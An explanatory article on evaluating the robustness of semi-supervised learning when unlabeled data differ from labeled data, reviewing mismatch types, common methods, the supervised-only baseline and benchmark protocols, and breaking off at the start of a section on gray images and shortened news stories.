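# How to evaluate the robustness of semi-supervised learning when labeled and unlabeled data differ

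## Semi-supervised learning and the ways its data can mismatch

Semi-supervised learning (SSL) is a type of machine learning in which a model learns to classify items from a small set of labeled examples and a much larger set of unlabeled ones. Every example has features, which are measurements that describe the item, such as the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review, or the columns of a table. A labeled example also includes the correct class. Labels are expensive because people have to supply them. For example, radiologists don't have time to mark the lesions on every scan in a hospital's archive, but SSL can make some use of the unmarked scans.

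Most SSL methods assume that the labeled and unlabeled data come from the same distribution. Methods in which the model labels data for itself still usually start from this assumption, according to *C-Score* (2026). *Robust semi-supervised learning in open environments* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) points out that in practice nobody checks the unlabeled data, because checking would take the labor that SSL is supposed to save. The unlabeled data may therefore lack some features, come from another source, or include examples of classes that the labeled data doesn't contain. A setting where this can happen is called an open environment.

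Using mismatched unlabeled data can give a worse model than ignoring it. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*. They trained classifiers to recognize six kinds of animals, added unlabeled pictures, some of which showed other things, and found that the error could rise above that of a model trained without unlabeled data. They did not re-tune the methods for this test, and they allow that re-tuning might narrow the gap. Evaluating the robustness of an SSL method means measuring how well its accuracy holds up as the mismatch grows, and whether it drops below that of a model trained on the labeled data alone.

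### How a model learns from unlabeled examples

Training a model means adjusting its parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly it is doing. In SSL the loss usually has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_s + \lambda_u \mathcal{L}_u$$

The supervised part $\mathcal{L}_s$ penalizes wrong answers on the labeled set $D_L$. The unsupervised part $\mathcal{L}_u$ depends only on the unlabeled set $D_U$, and the weight $\lambda_u$ sets how much $\mathcal{L}_u$ counts. Unlabeled data mostly provides information about the shape of the data. Oliver and colleagues illustrate this with points that form two interlocking crescents, one per class. A handful of labeled points leaves the boundary between the classes ambiguous, but the unlabeled points make the crescents visible, and a good boundary runs through the gap between them.

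There are two main ways of building $\mathcal{L}_u$. In pseudo-labeling, the model predicts a probability for each class on an unlabeled example. If the highest probability reaches a threshold $\tau$, training treats that class as the true label; otherwise it skips the example. For $n$ unlabeled examples the loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}(\max q_i \ge \tau)\, H(\hat{q}_i, q_i)$$

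where $q_i$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, $\hat{q}_i$ is the most probable class, the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the threshold is met and 0 otherwise, and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which here is just minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to its own pseudo-label.

Consistency regularization doesn't need labels of any kind. Each example goes through the model twice, each time with a random perturbation such as a small shift of the image. The loss is the squared distance between the two predictions. A slightly shifted picture of a horse is still a picture of a horse, so the two predictions should match.

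Many recent methods combine pseudo-labeling with consistency training. The best known is *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020), which simplifies more elaborate systems. It takes a pseudo-label from a lightly altered copy of an image (a flip, a shift of at most 12.5%), keeps it only if the model's confidence is above 0.95, and trains the model to predict that label for a heavily distorted copy. With 250 labeled images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, it reached 94.93% accuracy.

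However, a prediction can pass the confidence threshold and still be wrong. Suppose a classifier has to tell foxes from wolves, and it has learned to recognize foxes by their orange fur because its few labeled photographs are all in color. Some of the unlabeled photographs are black and white. The model computes a score $z$ for each photograph and converts it to a probability of "wolf", $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Photograph A, a black-and-white fox, gets a score of 3.0, which gives a probability of 0.953. This is above the threshold of 0.95, so the model trains on A as a wolf.

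One training step now raises A's score in proportion to the gap between its probability and 1, which is $1 - 0.953 = 0.047$. Suppose the step raises A's score by 4 times that gap, and raises the score of photograph B, another black-and-white fox that looks much like A, by 3.5 times the gap. A's score rises to 3.19, a probability of 0.960. B's score rises from 2.90 (0.948), just under the threshold, to 3.07 (0.955). B is then labeled "wolf" too, and on the next step both photographs train the model toward "wolf". If a person had labeled A correctly, the same step would have cut its score by $4 \times 0.953$, to −0.81, and the probability of "wolf" would have fallen to 0.31.

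Consistency regularization would not catch this error either. The model classifies both slightly shifted copies of A as wolves, so its predictions agree and the loss is close to zero. Wrong pseudo-labels also occur when the data match, but then the labeled set is likely to contain similar examples that correct the model. In this case, the labeled set contains no black-and-white foxes.

### Feature, distribution and label mismatch

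The definitions here follow the formal setting in *Realistic Evaluation of Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms in Open Environments* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2024). Labeled examples have features in a space $X_0$ and classes in a set $Y_0$, and come from a distribution $P_0(x,y)$. Mismatched unlabeled examples have features in $X_t$ and classes in $Y_t$, and come from $P_t$, where the mismatch level $t$ ranges from 0 to 1.

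- Feature mismatch means $X_t \neq X_0$: the unlabeled examples lack some features that the labeled ones have, or have extra ones.
- Distribution mismatch means that $X_t = X_0$ and $Y_t = Y_0$ but $P_t \neq P_0$: the features and classes are the same, and the examples come from a different distribution over them.
- Label mismatch means that $Y_t$ contains at least one class that is not in $Y_0$, an unseen class.

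| | Images | Text | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature mismatch | Labeled pictures are in color, unlabeled ones in grayscale | Labeled news stories are complete, unlabeled ones break off halfway | Labeled loan records list income, unlabeled ones have no such column |
| Distribution mismatch | Labeled animals are photographs, unlabeled ones are cartoons of the same species | Labeled reviews are about films, unlabeled ones about products; both are positive or negative | Labeled patients come from one hospital, unlabeled ones from another with an older population |
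| Label mismatch | Labeled faces belong to ten people, unlabeled ones to strangers | Labeled stories cover sport and politics, unlabeled ones also business | Labeled wines come from two grape varieties, unlabeled ones also from a third |

In an example from Oliver and colleagues, a big collection of random faces will almost never include any of the ten people in question.

Jia and colleagues assume that the probability of each class, given an example's complete features, is the same everywhere. This excludes some real cases, such as two doctors reading the same X-ray differently, which *Semi-supervised Deep Learning for Image Classification with Distribution Mismatch* (Calderon-Ramirez, Yang and Elizondo, 2022) lists as "concept shift".

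Terminology varies considerably between papers. Calderon-Ramirez and colleagues use "distribution mismatch" as an umbrella term that also covers unseen classes. *Robust Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, a survey by Guo, Zhou and Li (2022), uses "feature corruption" to mean noise that an attacker adds on purpose, and "label corruption" to mean unlabeled data in which some classes are far more common than others. Neither is the same as feature mismatch or label mismatch as defined above.

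### Missing features as a shift in distribution

Feature mismatch and distribution mismatch are less distinct than their definitions suggest. A model takes a fixed number of inputs, so if the unlabeled loan records lack an income column, it has to be filled with something. Jia and colleagues fill gaps in tables with the average from the labeled data, which gives every unlabeled record the same income. The two sets then have the same columns, and the remaining mismatch is formally one of distribution. Jia and colleagues describe missing features this way, as a distribution shift in which those features take default values. They treat label mismatch similarly, as a shift in which the missing classes have probability zero.

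This is correct, but filling in a feature also changes the relation between the features and the class. In the fox example, an animal that looks gray in a color photograph is nearly always a wolf, while in a black-and-white one it may just as often be a fox. The probability of each class given the *complete* features hasn't changed, but the model never gets the complete features, and the rule it learned from the labeled data is wrong for the inputs it does get. In an ordinary distribution mismatch, by contrast, each example still contains everything needed to classify it.

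A missing column is also easier to detect than an unlabeled patient from a different hospital, because the gap is visible without any labels. Guo and colleagues note in their 2025 review that the affected examples are easy to find and discard. Discarding them, however, loses whatever the model could have learned from them.

The theory keeps the kinds apart as well. Jia and colleagues prove an upper bound on a model's error in which each mismatch has a term of its own:

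- The label term is the share of the unlabeled distribution that falls in unseen classes.
- The feature term is the gap between two error rates on the unlabeled examples, one with their complete features and one with substitutes for the missing ones.
- The distribution term is the gap between the model's error rates on the unlabeled and the labeled distributions, once both have the same features and classes.

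The bound multiplies all of these terms by the fraction of mismatched examples that remains after the method has selected or weighted its data. The terms have different remedies: better guesses at missing features, alignment of the two distributions, and detection of examples from unseen classes. Because this is only an upper bound, a large term doesn't prove that the unlabeled data did any harm. Mismatched data improved the model in some of the paper's experiments.

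### Which data the model is tested on

What counts as a good result depends on the test data. In this problem, the test data come from the same distribution as the labeled data, $P_0$. For example, if the labeled photographs of foxes and wolves are in color, the classifier is tested on color photographs. Its predictions on unlabeled black-and-white photographs matter only because they affect training.

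SSL under distribution mismatch differs from domain adaptation, which also uses labeled and unlabeled data from different sources, mainly in which data the model is meant to classify. The same training data, such as labeled film reviews and unlabeled product reviews, could be used for either problem. If the goal is to classify product reviews, the problem is domain adaptation, and the unlabeled data are valuable because they differ from the labeled data. If the goal is to classify film reviews, the problem is SSL under distribution mismatch, and a model that adapts to the language of product reviews may lose accuracy on the test. Guo, Zhou and Li add that domain adaptation typically assumes plenty of labeled source data, whereas in SSL labels are scarce. Some researchers apply domain adaptation techniques to SSL by treating the unlabeled data as the source and the labeled data as the target,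 then reducing the difference between them.

Out-of-distribution detection is also a different task. It trains a model on many labeled examples, none of them foreign, and tests whether the model can recognize foreign examples in use. In SSL with label mismatch, the foreign examples are in the unlabeled training data, and the test set contains only the known classes. An SSL method may include a detector, but the method is scored by its accuracy on the known classes.

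Open-world SSL also requires the model to classify the unseen classes. Given ten labeled people and thousands of unlabeled strangers, the model would have to tell the strangers apart from one another. Robust SSL only requires that the strangers' data not make the model worse at recognizing the ten.

Testing on $P_0$ won't suit every application. If a clinic labels scans from its old machine but will use the model on scans from the new one, accuracy on the old scans doesn't measure how well the model will perform in use.

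### The methods that evaluations compare

Evaluations of robustness keep returning to the same methods. These eight take matching data for granted; the descriptions follow Jia and colleagues.

- Pseudo Label trains on the model's own most probable class, as described above.
- Pi-Model alters each unlabeled example twice at random and penalizes any difference between the two predictions.
- ICT (interpolation consistency training) blends pairs of examples and requires the prediction for the blend to match the same blend of their predictions.
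- UDA (unsupervised data augmentation) compares predictions before and after an alteration, and uses thresholds to select labeled examples as well as unlabeled ones.
- FixMatch combines pseudo-labels and consistency with one fixed threshold.
- FlexMatch lowers the threshold for classes that are harder to learn.
- FreeMatch adjusts the threshold to the stage of training and to the class, and adds a term that encourages balanced predictions across classes.
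- SoftMatch replaces the cutoff with weights, so that doubtful pseudo-labels count for less.

Another five aim at mismatched data.

- UASD averages several of the model's predictions for each unlabeled example and drops the example if the resulting confidence is low.
- CAFA scores examples in order to filter out unseen classes, then uses domain adaptation to reduce the distribution mismatch among the rest.
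- MTCF alternates between updating the classifier and updating a score for how foreign each unlabeled example is.
- OpenMatch combines the detection of unseen-class examples with a consistency loss.
- Fix-A-Step regards every unlabeled example as potentially useful, and changes the training steps so that the unlabeled loss does not damage accuracy on the labeled set.

Most of these five methods are designed for foreign examples, especially unseen classes. Only CAFA has a separate step for distribution mismatch, and none of them tries to infer missing features. Guo and colleagues, in a 2025 review, call feature mismatch in tables important and understudied. Methods that filter out foreign examples also have to learn the filter from the same few labels as the classifier. *IOMatch* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2023) found that when labels are extremely scarce, detecting and removing outliers can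 worsen the loss of accuracy because the detector is unreliable.

### The supervised-only baseline and safe SSL

A drop in accuracy under mismatch is hard to judge without a baseline, and the natural one is a supervised-only model of the same kind, trained on $D_L$ alone. *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model* (2025) uses this baseline in all its experiments, and Oliver and colleagues argue that it needs as much tuning as the SSL methods get. Suppose the baseline reaches 70% and an SSL method falls from 85% to 75% as the mismatch grows. The SSL method is still 5 points more accurate than the baseline, so the unlabeled data still help. If it fell to 65%, the user would get better accuracy by training without them.

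Safe SSL is the requirement that this last case never happens. For a learning algorithm $A$ and every unlabeled set $D_U$,

$$\mathrm{Acc}(A(D_L, D_U)) \ge \mathrm{Acc}(A(D_L))$$

where the right-hand side is the accuracy of the supervised-only baseline. An experiment can refute this with a single bad unlabeled set, but can't prove it, because there is always another set to try.

A robust SSL algorithm can still be unsafe, meaning that it performs worse than the baseline. Guo, Zhou and Li define an algorithm as robust if replacing clean unlabeled data with corrupted data changes its performance by at most a small $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ must be smaller than the difference between SSL on clean data and the baseline. They say that this keeps a robust model above the baseline, which is true if SSL on clean data beats the baseline. For example, if the baseline gets 70% and SSL gets 80% on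 clean data, $\epsilon$ is below 10 points and the model stays above 70%. But their condition uses the absolute difference, so an algorithm that gets 65% on clean data and 61% on corrupted data also counts as robust. Its accuracy changes by only 4 points, less than the 5-point difference on clean data, yet it ends up 9 points below the baseline.

Safety alone isn't enough either, because an algorithm that ignored $D_U$ would be perfectly safe but useless. In their 2025 review, Guo and colleagues therefore ask that an algorithm use the unlabeled data to improve accuracy and, in the worst case, perform no worse than the baseline.

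## Why accuracy on standard image benchmarks says little about robustness

Most SSL papers test their methods on data where a mismatch between labeled and unlabeled images can hardly occur. Researchers usually take a fully labeled image dataset and hide most of the labels, rather than collect unlabeled data separately.

### The label-hiding protocol

Oliver and colleagues described the usual procedure in 2018, and it has changed little since. With CIFAR-10 it works like this:

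1. Take the 50,000 training images, all of which have labels, and set the 10,000 test images aside.
2. Pick some training images at random, often the same number from each class, and keep their labels. These images form the labeled set $D_L$. In 2018 the usual number was 4,000, and recent papers go as low as 40.
3. Delete the labels of the other images, which form the unlabeled set $D_U$.
4. Train the model on both sets.
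5. Measure its accuracy on the test images, and average over a few repetitions with different random choices.

The other classic benchmark, SVHN (Street View House Numbers), consists of photographs of digits. Researchers typically keep 1,000 of its labels and hide more than 60,000.

This procedure assigns images to $D_L$ or $D_U$ at random, so both sets come from the same distribution, with the same features and the same classes. If someone has 10,000 color photographs of foxes and wolves and hides all but 100 of the labels, the unlabeled set consists of 9,900 color photographs of foxes and wolves. It can't contain a black-and-white photograph or a badger. A labeled set of 40 images may still be unrepresentative by chance, but this sampling error averages out over repetitions.

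A small exception occurs when some classes are more common than others, because taking the same number of labels from each class gives the labeled set different class frequencies from the unlabeled set. *CoVar* (2026), a paper on selecting pseudo-labels, describes SVHN as heavily imbalanced and takes 4, 10 or 25 labels per class from it. The resulting distribution mismatch is a mild side effect of the sampling and stays the same throughout the experiment.

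### One point on the curve

The argument against relying on such benchmarks has three premises:

1. A standard benchmark measures accuracy when the unlabeled data match. If accuracy is plotted against the mismatch level $t$, this is the single point $\mathrm{Acc}(0)$.
2. Robustness depends on the rest of the curve.
3. The curves of two methods can cross, so the method with the higher $\mathrm{Acc}(0)$ may have the lower accuracy at a larger $t$.

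Therefore, ranking methods by $\mathrm{Acc}(0)$ does not rank them by robustness. The first two premises are true by definition, but the third needs evidence. If the curves of different methods never crossed, $\mathrm{Acc}(0)$ would be a quick and adequate way to choose between them.

Jia and colleagues show that the method with the highest accuracy on matching data can fall below a supervised-only baseline when the data differ. They kept 20 labels per class from CIFAR-10 and turned a fraction $t$ of the unlabeled images gray, raising this mismatch level from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Every method started from the same network, pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images. SoftMatch had the highest accuracy on matching data, 66.1%, but as $t$ increased, its accuracy fell almost linearly to 45.3%, below the baseline's 47.3%.

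| Method | Acc(0), % | Lowest accuracy at any $t$, % | Average over all $t$, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftMatch | 66.1 | 45.3 | 55.9 |
| FreeMatch | 64.5 | 42.3 | 55.5 |
| MTCF | 62.5 | 31.6 | 49.6 |
| FixMatch | 55.1 | 43.0 | 51.7 |
| Pseudo Label | 52.4 | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| Pi-Model | 51.1 | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| UASD | 48.6 | 47.9 | 48.1 |
| Supervised-only | 47.3 | 47.3 | 47.3 |

When the labeled and unlabeled data matched, all 14 SSL methods in the experiment beat the baseline. Only Pseudo Label, Pi-Model and UASD stayed above it at every level of mismatch, and none of these three was among the best seven on matching data. Someone relying on the standard benchmark would choose SoftMatch over Pseudo Label because it scores almost 14 points higher, but if all their unlabeled images were gray, SoftMatch would score at least 6 points lower.

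A likely reason is that the methods with the highest $\mathrm{Acc}(0)$ rely most on the unlabeled data. SoftMatch gained 19 points over the baseline from matching unlabeled images, while Pseudo Label gained 5. A method that gains more from unlabeled data can lose more accuracy when those data are bad.

However, $\mathrm{Acc}(0)$ has a rank correlation of about 0.85 with average accuracy across the 14 methods, compared with about −0.6 with the lowest accuracy. Some of the correlation with the average arises because the average includes $\mathrm{Acc}(0)$, but the two methods that were best on matching data were also the best on average. If SoftMatch's accuracy declined as evenly as it appears to have, it stayed above the baseline until about 90% of the unlabeled images were gray. The standard benchmark is therefore misleading mainly for people who need protection against the worst case.

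The numbers are averages of three runs, and Jia and colleagues give no standard deviations. SoftMatch's 21-point fall is too large to be due to chance, but its final 2-point gap below the baseline could be. The grayscale test is also one of the harsher ones in the paper. When the researchers shortened unlabeled news stories instead, SoftMatch stayed above the baseline throughout.

Experiments with unseen classes give similar evidence. *C-Score* found that, on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, FlexMatch was the most accurate of four methods on clean data, at 79.2%, with a lead of more than 6 points. That lead disappeared when photographs of house numbers made up half of the unlabeled data. FlexMatch fell to 69.4%, slightly behind FixMatch at 70.5%. Accuracy varied between runs with standard deviations of up to 5.6 points, so this small difference doesn't show that FixMatch is better under mismatch.

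### What Oliver and colleagues tested in 2018

The best-known criticism of the standard protocol is a 2018 paper by Oliver and colleagues at Google Brain. Newer methods have replaced the ones it tested, so its experiments are now mostly of interest for their design. Only one experiment examined a mismatch between labeled and unlabeled data. The others tested whether the published accuracies were reliable even when the two matched.

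"Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms" first criticizes papers for using different networks and training procedures, which made their results hard to compare. It therefore implements several methods on one network, WRN-28-2, a standard 28-layer image classifier. Each method and the supervised-only baseline received 1,000 trials of an automatic search for good hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that training does not adjust).

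Oliver and colleagues found a smaller advantage for SSL than earlier work had. Laine and Aila had reported that Pi-Model cut the error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels from 34.85% to 12.36%, but Oliver and colleagues measured a fall from 20.26% to 16.37%. The different networks account for some of this, but most of the difference between the two gains is in the baseline error. Their best method reached 13.13% by combining virtual adversarial training, which perturbs each image in the direction that changes the prediction most, with a penalty on unconfident predictions. A larger network with stronger safeguards against overfitting reached 13.4% when they trained it on the 4,000 labeled images alone. They acknowledge that comparing different networks isn't fair to SSL, but the result shows that the choice of network can matter about as much as the unlabeled data.

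"Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms" compares SSL with transfer learning, in which a model first learns from a different labeled dataset and then trains on the few labels for the actual task. A WRN-28-2 network trained first on shrunken ImageNet pictures and then on 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels had an error of 12.09%, lower than any SSL method on the same network. ImageNet shares many classes with CIFAR-10, and when 252 similar classes were removed from ImageNet, the error rose to 12.91%, about level with the best SSL method. Transfer from ImageNet to the digits of SVHN didn't work well, so transfer learning depends on having a related dataset.

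The mismatch experiment used the six animal classes in CIFAR-10, with 400 labels each. Oliver and colleagues drew the unlabeled images from four classes and varied how many of those were animals, from all four to none (only vehicles). They plotted the error at each level of mismatch over five trials, next to the error of the supervised-only model. This plot is essentially a Robustness Analysis Curve for label mismatch, made six years before Jia and colleagues introduced the name. All the SSL methods tested got worse with mismatched classes.

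In a further experiment, the SSL methods became harder to tell apart as the number of labels increased. Another experiment used 1,000 SVHN labels and a growing number of unlabeled digits from a supplementary set of 531,131. The error generally fell but leveled off at about 80,000 images, and for Pi-Model and Pseudo Label it then rose slightly. The amount of unlabeled data therefore also affects how methods compare, which matters for any experiment that changes both this amount and the mismatch between labeled and unlabeled data.

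The last experiment concerned validation sets, the labeled examples that researchers use to choose hyperparameters. SVHN's standard validation set has about 7,000 images, so a paper that trains on 1,000 labels tunes its method on seven times as many. In practice, anyone who had those 7,000 labels would train on them. Oliver and colleagues estimated how many validation examples a reliable comparison requires with Hoeffding's inequality:

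$$P\left(|\bar{V} - E[V]| < p\right) > 1 - 2\exp(-2np^2)$$

Here $\bar{V}$ is the error measured on $n$ validation examples, $E[V]$ is the true error, and $p$ is the largest acceptable difference between them. To have 95% confidence that the measured error is within one percentage point of the true error, set $2\exp(-2np^2) = 0.05$ and $p = 0.01$, which gives $n = \ln 40 / 0.0002 \approx 18{,}400$. Many of the methods differed by about a point or less. With 100 validation examples, the same formula only guarantees, at 95% confidence, that the measured error is within about 14 points of the true error.

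This bound is conservative because two methods tend to make mistakes on the same images, which makes the difference between them easier to measure than either error. Oliver and colleagues therefore also measured differences directly on small validation sets, but with 100 images they still couldn't reliably tell the methods apart. The problem is worse when labeled and unlabeled data differ, because a user may not know how they differ and has too few labels to find settings that work by trial and error.

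Researchers have since adopted much of this advice. Comparisons often run every method on the same network and include a supervised-only baseline, and many start from a pretrained model, which combines SSL with transfer learning. Oliver and colleagues also recommended systematically varying the mismatch between labeled and unlabeled data, but it is still mostly papers about robustness that do this.

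### More tasks, mostly the same protocol

*USB* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a broader standard benchmark, applied 14 SSL methods to 15 tasks. It dropped CIFAR-10 and SVHN because the best SSL methods already nearly matched the accuracy of a model trained with all the labels on them. USB also starts from pretrained networks, which makes evaluation much faster. Testing FixMatch on all 15 tasks takes 39 days on a single graphics processor, compared with 335 days for five image tasks under the earlier protocol.

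| | Tasks | Pretrained network | Tasks with a separate unlabeled set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | CIFAR-100, STL-10, satellite images, medical images, bird species | Vision Transformer | STL-10, bird species |
| Language | Film, product and restaurant reviews, news topics, question topics | BERT | None |
| Audio | Music genres, spoken keywords, three sets of everyday sounds | Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT | One set of everyday sounds (FSDnoisy18k) |

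In 12 of USB's 15 tasks, the labeled and unlabeled data match because Wang and colleagues sampled the labeled examples from the training set. The labeled and unlabeled film reviews, for example, both come from IMDB. The other three datasets come already divided into labeled and unlabeled examples, so a mismatch is possible. But each has only one unlabeled set, and a single error rate isn't enough to tell how much of the error comes from mismatch and how much from the difficulty of the task. USB tests whether a method works on many kinds of data, but not whether it tolerates differences between labeled and unlabeled data.

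USB showed that SSL can be unsafe even without mismatch. On CIFAR-100 with 200 labels, MixMatch, which trains on blends of labeled and unlabeled images, had an error of 37.4%, compared with 35.6% for the supervised-only model. In other cases the gains were large. On satellite images with 20 labels, a successor of MixMatch cut the error from 27.1% to 4.5%. A standard benchmark can therefore reveal an unsafe method if it includes a supervised-only baseline.

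Wang and colleagues provide no validation data for the vision tasks. They report the best result among all the versions of the model saved during training, because methods learn at different speeds and they consider it unfair to stop them all at the same point. Without a validation set, the best version can only be chosen by its accuracy on the test set. This is a particular problem for measuring robustness, because if wrong pseudo-labels gradually spoil a model, its accuracy rises and then falls, and reporting the peak hides the fall. A user with no spare labels can't tell when to stop training to get that peak accuracy.

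### The case for the standard protocol

Label-hiding benchmarks are worth keeping. They take little work to make because the labels already exist, and researchers can use the hidden labels to check how many pseudo-labels were correct. They also let readers compare results across papers, such as when two papers use CIFAR-10 with 40 labels and the same network. Researchers have no equally familiar way to construct a mismatch between labeled and unlabeled data.

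Testing robustness also takes more computation. The experiments by Jia and colleagues used six levels of mismatch with three runs each, which meant 18 runs per method and dataset instead of three. If two kinds of mismatch vary at once, the six levels become 36 combinations. Jia and colleagues describe finding a way to evaluate combined mismatches with less computation as an unsolved problem.

Because the labeled and unlabeled data match in this protocol, mismatch can't explain poor accuracy at $t = 0$, and the comparison with the baseline shows how well the method uses good unlabeled data. Every robustness curve needs this starting point. Without it, 55% accuracy at $t = 1$ could mean that the method lost 20 points or that it was never any better.

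In some applications, $\mathrm{Acc}(0)$ is the right metric. If a hospital picks scans at random from its archive and has radiologists label them, the labeled and unlabeled scans match for the same reason they do in the benchmark. Oliver and colleagues recommend SSL for this situation in particular. The standard protocol simulates random labeling well, but it doesn't simulate someone labeling the scans they have and then downloading more from elsewhere.

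### How papers in 2025 and 2026 report results

Many recent papers still follow the standard protocol. *CoVar* reports results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and STL-10 with several numbers of labels per class, and uses the remaining training images as unlabeled data. *Semi-Supervised Masked Autoencoders* (2026) compares its method's accuracy with that of a supervised-only baseline on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and cites consistent gains across different fractions of labeled data as evidence of robustness. But a method that works with fewer labels can still fail when the unlabeled data come from a different source than the labeled data.

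Some papers vary one kind of distribution mismatch. *Keep It on a Leash* (2025) tests its method on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which some classes are much more common than others, and changes the class frequencies of the unlabeled data. But the unlabeled images still come from the same collections as the labeled ones. The paper takes its default settings from USB, as does *Beyond Distribution Estimation* (2026), which reports means and standard deviations over three runs. Both use WRN-28-2, the network Oliver and colleagues chose in 2018, instead of USB's Vision Transformers.

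*USE* (2026), a paper on filtering unlabeled data, reports accuracy at five levels of contamination, from 0% to 80%, along with the slope of the decline and a supervised-only baseline. One of its experiments shows why the baseline is needed. On Yelp reviews with 250 labels, Pseudo Label's accuracy fell only from 59.95% with clean data to 59.50% when 80% of the unlabeled reviews came from IMDB. This small drop is weak evidence of robustness because the baseline was 59.92%. Pseudo Label had gained almost nothing from the clean reviews, so there was little gain for contamination to erase.

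*C-Score*, which has the same first author as *USE*, argues that test accuracy can be misleading even when researchers add mismatched data. When house numbers made up half of the unlabeled data for CIFAR-10, FixMatch's accuracy fell only from 71.3% to 70.5%. But its predictions for the unlabeled images became concentrated in a few classes. An index of this concentration, which is zero when predictions are spread evenly, rose from 0.14 to 0.55. *C-Score* treats the concentration as damage that accuracy hides, and calls this "accuracy masking".

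The evidence for hidden damage is weak. The model has to assign each house number to some class, so if it puts most of them into one or two, the index rises even if the model classifies the other images as well as before. The accuracies are also each run's best result on the test set, while the index is an average over the last ten rounds of training, so the two may reflect different points in training. When the added images came from STL-10, whose images are much more like CIFAR-10's, FixMatch's accuracy fell by 8 points while the index rose only from 0.14 to 0.15.

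## Test datasets with constructed mismatch

To plot accuracy against mismatch, researchers need datasets in which they control how much the unlabeled data differ from the labeled data. They can make one by taking a fully labeled dataset, hiding most of the labels, and damaging or replacing some of the unlabeled examples. Jia and colleagues did this with tables, images and text, and listed the steps in an appendix. These details matter because the same mismatch level can mean very different things in different datasets.

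### What the mismatch level controls

Jia and colleagues write $\theta(t)$ for the fraction of unlabeled examples that are mismatched at level $t$. An unlabeled set of $n_u$ examples then contains

$$(1-\theta(t))\,n_u \ \text{examples from } P_0 \quad \text{and} \quad \theta(t)\,n_u \ \text{examples from } P_t$$

where $P_0$ is the distribution of the labeled data and $P_t$ is the mismatched one. An experimenter can raise the mismatch in two ways. In a share design, $\theta(t) = t$ and $P_t$ is the same at every level above 0, so a higher $t$ means more mismatched examples. In a severity design, $\theta(t) = 1$, so all the unlabeled examples are mismatched, and a higher $t$ means that they differ more from the labeled ones.

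Suppose the unlabeled set has 1,000 photographs of foxes and wolves, and $t = 0.4$. In a share design, 400 photographs are gray and 600 are in full color. In a severity design, all 1,000 have lost 40% of their color. A method that detects and drops gray photographs still has 600 full-color ones to learn from in the share design. In the severity design, it can only keep all 1,000 faded photographs or drop them all.

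The error bound from Jia and colleagues also changes differently with $t$ in the two designs, because its mismatch terms scale with the fraction of mismatched examples left after selection. Without selection, that fraction is $t$ in a share design, so for a given model the part of the bound due to mismatch rises linearly with $t$. In a severity design the fraction is always 1, and the shape of the rise depends entirely on the data.

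Jia and colleagues use severity designs for feature and distribution mismatch in tabular data, and share designs for everything else. In their 2025 review, Guo and colleagues describe a higher $t$ as meaning more mismatched examples, but this is true only of the share designs. The table below gives the sample sizes that follow from the recipes.

| Dataset | Unlabeled data | Labeled | Unlabeled | Test | $\theta(t)$ |
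|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Missing features | 15 | 75 | 60 | 1 |
| Wine | Missing features | 15 | 89 | 74 | 1 |
| Letter | Missing features | 130 | 10,000 | 9,870 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gray images | 200 | up to 24,800 | probably 10,000 | $t$ |
| CIFAR-100 | Gray images | 2,000 | up to 23,000 | probably 10,000 | $t$ |
| AG News | Half the words missing | 100 | 30,000 to 50,000 | 59,900 | $t$ |
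| Iris | Far from class center | 15 | about 15 | 60 | 1 |
| Wine | Far from class center | 15 | about 18 | about 74 | 1 |
| Letter | Far from class center | 130 | about 2,000 | about 9,870 | 1 |
| Image-CLEF | Another image collection | 100 | 250 | 250 | $t$ |
| IMDB/Amazon | Product reviews | 100 | up to 24,950 | 24,950 | $t$ |

These counts are correct if the experiments used the 50,000 training images of each CIFAR dataset, the 120,000 training stories of AG News, and all 50,000 labeled IMDB reviews.

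### Tables with missing features

The three tables are old and widely used. Iris has four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. Wine has 13 chemical measurements for each of 178 wines from three grape varieties. Letter has 16 numeric features for each of 20,000 printed capital letters.

For feature mismatch, Jia and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Split the table into two halves.
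2. From the first half, keep the labels of five rows per class as $D_L$, and use the other rows as the test set.
3. Hide the labels of the second half, which becomes $D_U$.
4. Remove $t \times d$ of the $d$ features from the unlabeled rows at random.
5. Fill each gap with that feature's average in the labeled data.

Iris has only four features, so the six levels of $t$ don't all give different numbers of missing features. The product $t \times d$ is 0, 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. If the experimenter rounds down, no feature is missing at $t = 0.2$, just as at $t = 0$. If the experimenter rounds to the nearest whole number, two features are missing at both $t = 0.4$ and $t = 0.6$.

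At $t = 1$, all the features are missing, so the 75 unlabeled flowers in iris all become the same row of averages, taken from the 15 labeled flowers. These averages will be close to those of the whole dataset, which are 5.8 cm for sepal length, 3.1 cm for sepal width, 3.8 cm for petal length and 1.2 cm for petal width.

A pseudo-labeling method will treat all 75 copies the same way. If the model's most probable species has a probability of 0.60, no copy reaches a threshold of 0.95, and training continues as if there were no unlabeled data. If the probability is 0.96, every copy gets the same pseudo-label. The deep learning methods add random noise to each row, so the copies differ during training, but the noise contains no information about flowers. A method that keeps its accuracy at $t = 1$ may have made no use of the unlabeled data, and a real user would throw away a table with every column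 empty. A more useful maximum for $t$ would leave at least some features in place.

The description is also unclear about whether all the unlabeled rows lose the same features. Suppose six of letter's 16 features are missing. If they are the same six in every row, the unlabeled data contain no values for those features, as when a hospital never performs a certain test. If each row loses a different random six, the problem is much easier, because about 62% of the values in every column remain and a method could use them to estimate the missing ones.

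### Gray images and shortened news stories

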